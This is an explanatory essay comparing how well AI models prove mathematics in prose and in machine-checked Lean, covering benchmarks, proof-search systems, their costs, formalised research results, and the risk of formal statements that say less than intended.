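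*MA-ProofBench* allows a better comparison because the same models tried to prove the same theorems both informally and formally. It has 100 theorems from undergraduate textbooks and 100 from PhD qualifying exams. For each theorem, each model wrote one informal proof, which GPT-5.5 graded, and 32 formal proofs, which Lean checked. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote fully correct informal proofs for 90 of the undergraduate theorems and 75 of the PhD theorems.

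| Model | Theorems proved informally, 1 attempt | Theorems proved in Lean, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 165 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 151 of 200 | 9 of 200 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 108 of 200 | 1 of 200 |

GLM-5.1 succeeded in only 2 of 3,200 attempts (0.06%) to formally prove the undergraduate theorems, and both successes must have been proofs of the same theorem. It failed in all 3,200 attempts on the harder theorems.

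A formal prover with a low success rate can still be useful, because it doesn't present its failures as proofs. Suppose that on 100 Putnam problems the informal model gives 83 right proofs and 17 wrong ones, while the formal prover gives 13 right proofs and returns no proof for the rest. If a right proof earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the informal model scores 83 − 17c and the formal prover scores 13. The formal prover is better once c exceeds about 4.1, so it suits anyone who wants to be more than 80% sure of a proof before relying on it.

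The calculation assumes that the user can't tell the 17 wrong proofs from the rest. Incorrect solutions rarely come with a warning. Of more than 1,700 that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 produced all but five of those.

However, a second model could filter the proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human graders on 89% of proofs. If it were equally accurate on right and wrong proofs, it would pass about 74 of the 83 right ones and 2 of the 17 wrong ones. The formal prover would then be the better choice only for someone who needs to be about 97% sure.

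### Strong in prose, weak in Lean

GLM-5.1 proved more theorems in prose than DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking but fewer in Lean. Pu and colleagues conclude that success in Lean also depends on knowing Mathlib, handling types correctly and proving the small goals that prose leaves out. A model learns these skills mainly from formal proofs, and training data contain far more ordinary mathematics than Lean code.

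Results from a much smaller model support this explanation. Nemotron-3-Nano uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but NVIDIA trained it on a large number of Lean proofs. It proved 4 of the 100 undergraduate theorems in 32 attempts, against 1 for GLM-5.1, but none of the PhD-level theorems. The best of the specialised formal provers proved 9 undergraduate theorems and only 1 of the harder ones, so familiarity with Lean isn't enough when the mathematics is difficult.

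Yuan and colleagues also tested models in both forms. For suitable problems, they replaced "prove that the quantity equals this formula" with "calculate the quantity", so a model could answer without writing a proof.

| Model | Correct direct answers | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.0% | 10.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 4.9% | 10.6% |
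| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base version | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| The same after training on examples | 32.1% | 9.1% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 11.3% |

The columns aren't directly comparable. A correct answer can come from a guess or a faulty argument, and only some of the problems had a direct-answer version. The Lean percentages also seem to be shares of all 320 problems, although only 298 have Lean statements. Dividing by 298 would raise GPT-5.4's score to only 11.4%.

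GPT-5.4 and the specialised Goedel-Prover-SFT have the same score in Lean, but GPT-5.4 gives 13 times as many correct direct answers. When Yuan and colleagues told the models which theorem or idea was most useful for a problem, two general DeepSeek models proved more in Lean, whereas two versions of Goedel-Prover proved considerably less. The specialised models seem to depend on familiar patterns of Lean code, which extra prose may disrupt.

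The last three rows come closest to measuring how training for checkable solutions affects accuracy. As DeepSeek trained this model to write Lean proofs, its score on direct answers rose by 11 points, which would mean no loss of accuracy relative to the starting model. But the percentages fit a test of only 81 questions, on which 11 points is nine more correct answers. On Yuan and colleagues' multiple-choice test of which theorem or idea a problem calls for, the same training reduced the model's score from 53% to 34%. DeepSeek also has no version trained equally long on informal mathematics, so we can't tell from these results whether Lean training was better or worse for accuracy than informal training.

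### How fair the comparisons are

These studies measure how much less a solver can do when it must produce a formal proof. They don't measure a legibility tax in the strict sense. Measuring that would require training one model to be right in prose and an otherwise identical one to be right in Lean.

The Open Proof Corpus compares Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model that specialises in Lean, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest general models of its time. But using a general model for both informal and Lean proofs wouldn't have narrowed the gap. With a single attempt and ten tool calls, GPT-5 solved only 28 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in Lean, or 4%.

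The number of attempts favoured the formal side. Goedel-Prover-V2 had up to 184 attempts at each problem, and the models in *MA-ProofBench* had 32 formal attempts for each informal one. More attempts help a formal prover a great deal because Lean automatically identifies any correct proof. With informal proofs, a person or model has to choose the best one. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and choose among them by comparing pairs, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 47%. A similar gain here would widen the informal lead.

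Giving a model tools helps more than giving it more attempts. The models in *MA-ProofBench* apparently wrote each proof in one go, without compiling drafts or searching the library. A person who had to write Lean that way would often fail too. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 alone proved about 34 problems. When the same model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it could search the library and correct its drafts, and it proved 21 problems it had failed alone. Most of those proofs were short and used no intermediate results, so the model had probably lacked the right library theorem more often than the mathematical idea.

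Informal grading introduces errors that checking in Lean doesn't. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%. Even if every error were a flawed proof marked correct, Gemini's score would fall only from 83% to about 78%. The true error rate could be higher than 5%, since both judges may miss the same subtle mistake. In *MA-ProofBench* a language model graded the informal proofs, but even if a third of those it accepted from GLM-5.1 were wrong, 110 would be correct, whereas GLM-5.1 proved only one theorem in Lean.

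Such errors matter more in research, where there is no reference solution. Jiang and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 because they shared a sign error. A formal proof can't contain that kind of error.

Faulty translations can distort formal scores in either direction. No prover can succeed on a Lean statement that is false, and success on a statement that is too weak means little. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that confirmed 398 defects by machine, including false statements and theorems that hold only because their assumptions can never be met.

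Models may also have been trained on solutions to the problems, which could have given the informal models an advantage. Prose solutions to Putnam problems are widely available, but PutnamBench's creators left formal proofs out of their release to keep them out of training data (Tsoukalas, 2024). Dekoninck and colleagues think the gap is too large for this to explain, and the size of the gap in *MA-ProofBench* supports this view.

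### Programs and their proofs

A program can also be correct without its author being able to prove it. For example, a program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time. A few test runs would convince most people that it works. To prove that it always returns n(n + 1)/2, a solver has to find a claim that stays true as the program runs, in this case that the total after k additions is k(k + 1)/2. The solver then has to show that the claim still holds after the next addition, which follows from k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. This claim doesn't appear in the code, so a model might write the program correctly and still fail to prove it.

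Specialised provers now do very well at this kind of proof. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* page reports that Aleph scored 100% and Aristotle 96.8% on VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of verified programs. Logical Intelligence built Aleph to prove properties of code and only later found that it was also good at competition mathematics.

These scores suggest that the provers can verify nearly all correct programs, at least those like VERINA's. They don't measure how often a general model that writes a correct program can also prove it correct. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. If a sorting program's specification required only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

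### Which gaps have closed

The gap on PutnamBench has closed. When Tsoukalas announced the benchmark in July 2024, the methods its creators tested had solved one of its 640 Lean problems. By January 2026 Aleph had solved 668 of 672, and in August it became the first on the leaderboard to solve all of them. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems with perfect scores at the end of September. Four received the final answers in the problem statements, as did the informal models in the Open Proof Corpus. The fifth, Midas Prover, had to find the answers itself. An informal model can at most match a perfect score, whatever its results on the 558 problems that Dekoninck and colleagues left out.

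Some of the lost accuracy has become a computing bill. In January 2026, Aleph's results depended heavily on how much it could spend on each problem:

| Spending limit per problem | Problems solved, of 672 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | $23 |
| $400 | 637 | $54 |
| $1,400 | 668 | $68 |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) describes the complete run. Each problem took an average of six hours, $74 and 2,538 Lean checks. The average proof was 924 lines long, while a prose solution to a Putnam problem usually fits on a page or two. Under Leike's method, the tax would be the extra compute needed to match an informal solver, but nobody has published how much compute equally accurate informal solutions to these problems would take. During the run, Aleph also found and corrected 28 Lean statements that didn't match the original problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted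 all the corrections.

By August 2026 the problems had been public in Lean for two years, so the newest competition is a better test of whether provers can solve unfamiliar problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's system solved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the contest and the other 4 in the following days. Its proof of the first problem was 652 lines long.

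Within months, models were also proving graduate-level mathematics. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave general models 200 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams. The models could search Mathlib and run Lean code, and had 40 turns to submit a proof. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of the problems. In October 2026, three Claude models and Aleph proved all 100 private problems in a later version of the benchmark, and four other general models each proved 99.

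Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, warns against comparing scores from different versions, but the later version includes results for some older models under the same rules. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026 proved 26% of the problems, while Gemini 4 Argon proved 99%. The newer models are also cheap to run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved all 100 problems at an average cost of 56 cents and in under six minutes each, compared with $9.35 and 18 minutes for Aleph. General models have therefore caught up with specialised provers on this test.

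A low score on the same leaderboard doesn't always mean that a model is weak at mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% because it usually used up its 40 turns without submitting a proof. Nearly all the proofs it did submit were correct. The rules also vary between systems. Aristotle, which scored 86%, could search the web and write separate supporting lemmas, while the general models had no internet access and had to fit everything into one proof.

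The general models that produced these results might not do as well on *MA-ProofBench* or *MathAdv*, whose published scores come from earlier models that mostly worked without tools. But both benchmarks test mathematics at the same level as Vals AI's benchmark, so the near-zero scores from 2025 and early 2026 are a poor guide to what current models can do in Lean.

Formal provers still fail on harder problems. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems but only 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench. On a set of 41 theorems from research papers, Aleph proved 14, and the next best systems, including GPT-5.5, proved 7. *AutoformBench* (2026) instructs models to build any definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks, and prompts them to keep working if they give up early.

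Informal solvers also fail on some research problems. Jiang and colleagues describe a test from October 2026 in which 30 experts graded prose solutions to ten unpublished research problems. GPT-6 Astra passed on seven, and ProofCouncil, the best system, on nine. Nobody has published formal attempts at the same ten problems, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining difficulty in Lean comes from the mathematics and how much from writing it formally.

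## Turning informal solutions into machine-checked proofs

A model that can prove a theorem in prose but not in Lean can still contribute to a Lean proof if other software helps with the formal language. The 2022 paper *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* introduced the method behind many current systems. A person or a model drafts a proof in prose, a language model turns the draft into a formal outline with gaps, and an automated prover fills the gaps. The outlines raised the prover's success rate on a set of competition problems from 20.9% to 39.3%.

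That prover searched for proofs using hand-written rules, and the method couldn't split a gap that was still too hard. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that fills gaps with a language model trained to write Lean and keeps splitting the gaps this model can't fill.

### From a prose proof to a Lean proof

Take the claim that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive integers. Someone first has to state in Lean that 6 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2) for every integer n. Hilbert starts from a formal statement like this and gives the specialised prover four attempts at a complete proof. A good prover would probably prove this one immediately, but suppose it fails.

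A general reasoning model then searches Mathlib for useful theorems and writes a proof in prose. One of any two consecutive integers is even, and one of any three is a multiple of 3. The product is therefore divisible by both 2 and 3, and so by 6. The model turns this argument into an outline:

```
theorem six_dvd (n : Int) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
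  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  omega
```

Each "sorry" marks a gap. The last line uses a linear arithmetic tactic to derive the theorem from the two claims above it. Lean can now confirm that the theorem follows from those claims, but not that the claims are true. If the claim that 2 divides the product were replaced with the claim that 4 does, Lean would still accept the outline, even though the new claim is false when n is 1 and the product is 6.

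Hilbert next turns each gap into a separate theorem and gives the prover four attempts at it. If they all fail, the reasoning model judges whether the claim is true and correctly stated. It should reject the claim about 4 as false, and Hilbert would then write a new outline. If a claim passes this check, the reasoning model tries to write a short Lean proof and uses Lean's error messages to correct it.

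For divisibility by 3, the model might first try the linear-arithmetic tactic again. Lean would report a failure because the tactic treats the whole product as one unknown number. The model could then consider three cases. If n = 3k, the first factor is a multiple of 3. If n = 3k + 1, the third factor is 3(k + 1), and if n = 3k + 2, the second factor is 3(k + 1). If the model couldn't write the proof, the system would make these cases the gaps of a new outline and repeat the process, up to five levels deep. Once no gaps remain, the system joins the pieces and has Lean check the result.

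Kim and Lee's translator could leave out an addition because a small language model judged the result. In Hilbert, a missing step leaves a gap that Lean reports. Mistakes in the prose proof or the outline waste computation, but they can't get into the finished proof.

### What the prose contributes

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert on PutnamBench and on miniF2F, a set of 244 high-school competition problems. Every Hilbert version below uses Goedel-Prover-V2 as its specialised prover.

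| System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, 16,384 attempts | 49.1% | not reported |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, 4 attempts | 74.6% | not reported |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, correcting its own errors, up to 1,024 and 184 attempts | 92.6% | 13.4% |
| Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b as the reasoning model | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoning model | 99.2% | 70.0% |

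The PutnamBench column is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved almost 83% of Dekoninck and colleagues' Putnam problems in prose, and combining it with the prover closed most of the gap between prose and Lean. Hilbert did no better on PutnamBench than the prover alone when the weaker gpt-oss-120b replaced Gemini. Splitting a problem into parts therefore helps only if the reasoning model finds a good way to split it.

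Hilbert's gain on miniF2F depends on the baseline. Its best score is 24.6 points above the prover's score with four attempts, but only 6.6 points above the prover's best published result. Varambally and colleagues emphasise the smaller figure.

Delta Prover, another 2025 system, offers a cleaner comparison because it uses only a general model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a nominal budget of 16,384 attempts, it solved 95.9% of miniF2F, while the same model solved 49.1% with the same number of independent attempts. Gemini's mathematics and Lean were evidently good enough for most of these problems, but it needed to work on smaller pieces and get feedback on its errors.

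Hilbert uses a lot of computation. On the miniF2F problems that it had to split, it called the reasoning model 548 times and the prover 391 times on average, and the two models wrote about 3.6 million tokens. If a prose solution takes 20,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Hilbert used 180 times as many. Without searching Mathlib, it needed even more calls to the reasoning model, 862, and solved slightly fewer problems.

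ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, also from 2025, combine similar methods in different ways. Seed-Prover revises its Lean proofs over nested rounds of feedback, and it solved 243 of the 244 miniF2F problems and 50.4% of PutnamBench. Aristotle proposes lemmas in prose and searches for Lean proofs of them, and it uses a separate solver for geometry. Neither system's overall score shows how much the prose contributed.

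Their successors in 2026 differ mainly in what they keep from one attempt to the next. According to Jiang and colleagues, LEAP and Goedel-Architect maintain a plan of the proof and revise it as parts succeed or fail. DreamProver and ProofEvolve also save lemmas or proof patterns to reuse on other problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to use Lean and other tools through reinforcement learning, whereas Numina-Lean-Agent gives those tools to a general coding agent without training it as a prover. Jiang and colleagues caution that such designs often add specialised models, parallel attempts and computation together. Readers can't tell which of these raised a score unless the compared systems have equal budgets.

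### Closing one step of a textbook proof

All these systems rely on small gaps being easier to prove than whole theorems. *ProofGap*, the 2026 benchmark of single steps from textbook solutions, measures how much easier they are. It sampled 280 steps, each from a different exercise, and gave each model eight attempts at every step and eight at every complete exercise.

| Model | Single steps proved | Complete exercises proved |
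|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the two best models, proved the same number of single steps, but GPT-5.6-sol proved 50% more complete exercises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was far better than the small specialised prover at single steps but slightly worse at complete exercises. These results clearly show that filling gaps in a proof and organising a whole proof are different abilities.

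An average exercise in the full benchmark has 8.66 steps. If a model proves each step with probability 0.879, independently of the others, it completes all of them about 33% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol achieved 21.4% on complete exercises, so the comparison is some evidence that splitting exercises into steps helps. But splitting also uses more computation, because each step gets its own eight attempts. A complete proof also had to fit within the same 8,192 tokens as a single step, so some attempts may have run out of tokens.

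The step scores also overstate how well a system would do if it had to start from scratch. Each step comes with everything the textbook solution has established so far. That solution also follows an approach that works, whereas Hilbert's reasoning model has to find one itself.

The difficulty varies by topic. On the full set of steps, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 44% of the steps on functions and limits but only 20% of the steps on integrals that depend on a parameter. Working with these integrals often requires a solver to justify exchanging a limit and an integral. The model proved 1% of the complete exercises on these integrals.

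### The Mathematical Olympiad in prose and in Lean

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year, so systems can't have memorised the solutions. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof worked on the algebra, number theory and combinatorics problems in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 on the geometry problem in its own formal language. Experts first had to translate the problems into these languages by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, while contestants have nine hours in all.

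A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in prose within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 points. Aristotle, the best formal system, matched them by solving five with machine-checked proofs, and Seed-Prover reached the silver-medal standard in Lean. Open provers were still far behind on PutnamBench. These scores don't account for computation, which differed between systems.

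### Research results that arrived with Lean proofs

By late 2026, AI companies were publishing Lean proofs alongside some of their largest results, even though one might expect formalisation to fail more often for research mathematics than for olympiad problems. Research mathematics often uses concepts that are missing from Mathlib, which already has most of the elementary concepts that olympiad problems use.

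The best figures on the added time come from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI constructed a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth external force, reaches unbounded speed in finite time. Jiang and colleagues report that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens to find the proof, which fills 166 pages. Formalising and checking it in Lean took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours. This added 19% to the elapsed time, but may have added a larger or smaller percentage to the computation.

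Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP. The theorem concerns a function called the permanent, which resembles the determinant but has only plus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large matrix efficiently. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

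As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's paper proves that an n × n permanent requires at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

operations, where Ω hides a constant factor. A polynomial such as $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$ with logarithms to base 2, and for large n the power 4/3 outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still exceeds every polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs came with Lean versions, and that these certify correctness well beyond what a journal would normally require.

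*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. The Lean code is about 73,000 lines long, or roughly 1,000 for each page of the paper. If a page holds 40 lines, the formal version is about 26 times as long as the prose. This ratio is usually called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

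The ratio is a poor guide to how much work formalisation requires. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI's Lean code is 440,000 lines long, six times the length of Anthropic's, although it proves the slightly weaker bound. Much of the length must depend on how a system writes Lean and how much supporting theory it builds.

Some of the length is unavoidable, because Lean requires details that mathematicians leave out. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short proof about randomised algorithms. The proof runs a fast algorithm $n^k$ times on altered random bits and accepts if any run accepts. Anyone in the field can see that the combined procedure is still fast, and an earlier prose version of the proof on the same blog didn't mention this. Proving in Lean that the procedure is fast means working through how a Turing machine,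 the standard mathematical model of a computer, would alter the bits and combine the runs.

The same proof also needs $n^k 2^{-n}$ to be less than 1. With k = 2, that fails for inputs of length 2, 3 and 4, so the Lean version has to treat short inputs separately.

### Extra work or lost results?

Formalising a proof can take considerable extra work. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier mathematics, most of which nobody had formalised in Lean. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year project to formalise it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents completed a Lean proof in 11 days. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

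The formal proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and took about six billion output tokens. That is under a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents wrote while looking for their Navier–Stokes proof. The two companies' tokens aren't strictly comparable, but formalising even a very long known proof seems to take much less computation than some discoveries do. A person only occasionally told the agents which part to do next. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project, but succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

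Smaller projects need much less. Anthropic's researchers took three days and three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Making the proofs of these results checkable took extra work but didn't prevent anyone from obtaining the theorems. The extra work does sometimes delay publication. When the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced related results on fluid equations in September, he released three with finished Lean proofs and held back a fourth because its verification was still running.

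Published Lean proofs don't show how often formalisation still loses correct results, because companies publish them when formalisation has succeeded. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and only about 45% came with any Lean code. Some of the rest may not have been formalised yet, since OpenAI published a Lean proof of one prominent result about memory-limited computation shortly after releasing the paper. Others may contain arguments that the system couldn't formalise, or that were wrong, like the three papers that OpenAI withdrew. To measure the loss, researchers could take a random sample of correct prose proofs and count how many a system can formalise within a fixed budget.

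Formalisation might even help a system find proofs. Anthropic says that Claude often writes Lean while still working on a new result, and appears to use the partial proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. If so, formalisation would increase accuracy rather than reduce it, but this is only an observation, without a comparison to a model that works in prose alone.

The extra computation also has to be weighed against the human work it replaces. When Wiles first presented his proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed about a year to repair it. People still check AI proofs this way when there is no formal version. Aaronson quotes three computer scientists who published a faster algorithm for a classic network problem in November 2026. An OpenAI model had supplied the main ideas, and the researchers carefully verified the argument before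 simplifying it.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to interpreting claims about Lean proofs, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\ge 3,\quad a^n+b^n\neq c^n.$$

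This omits the theorem's requirement that the numbers be positive. The omission is easy to miss, but it makes the statement false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

No one could prove that version because it is false, so a prover's failure might at least raise suspicion. A formal statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous because a system can prove it. Xena gives a real example from OpenAI's October release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume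 so.

The same problem arose with a more famous result. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models rather than a mechanical check compared its Lean proof with the printed one. A model that misread the theorem when writing the Lean statement could misread it again when reviewing that statement.

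Even a short statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom Math's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that formally states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, and about 5,600 of those contain definitions that determine what the theorem says. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that those definitions are right.

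A successful proof is reasonable evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group that belongs on the list. If they did, the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and no one could prove it. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, so a successful proof can't rule out mistakes that make a theorem weaker.

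### How people catch mistranslations

The most direct method is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics and compare it with the original problem, which reveals missing conditions or weakened claims. For *MA-ProofBench*, Pu and colleagues had three experts translate each Lean statement this way, and sent it back for revision unless at least two approved it.

Checking every translation by hand takes too long for tens of thousands of statements. *ProofGap* used several language models to compare each translation with its source, and a person examined every case that at least one model flagged. This saves most of the human work, but it misses any error that all the models overlook.

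If an expert has already stated the theorem in a trusted library, a program can compare the two statements. Anthropic used one to confirm that its version of Fermat's Last Theorem matched Mathlib's, which rules out the mistake about 0. A new theorem usually has no trusted version to compare with. For concepts missing from Mathlib, Jiang and colleagues describe a system called Theo that tests its own definitions by proving properties they ought to have. For instance, a definition of area should give a unit square an area of 1.

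Other checks guard against faults in the software. Lean had a bug in August 2026 that could have let a false theorem through, so reviewers may want more than one program to approve an important proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes such a review of the proof published in November. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and compared the copy of Mathlib with the official one byte for byte. Two independently written checkers also accepted the full proof, one in under 28 minutes. Another comparison confirmed that the theorems matched separately published formal statements, though someone still has to read those statements.

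Few people have the hardware for a review on this scale. Xena's author ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. No one expects to learn the argument by reading 13 million lines of Lean, either. Anthropic says that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can understand, so a system meant to produce both has to write the proof once in Lean and once for human readers.
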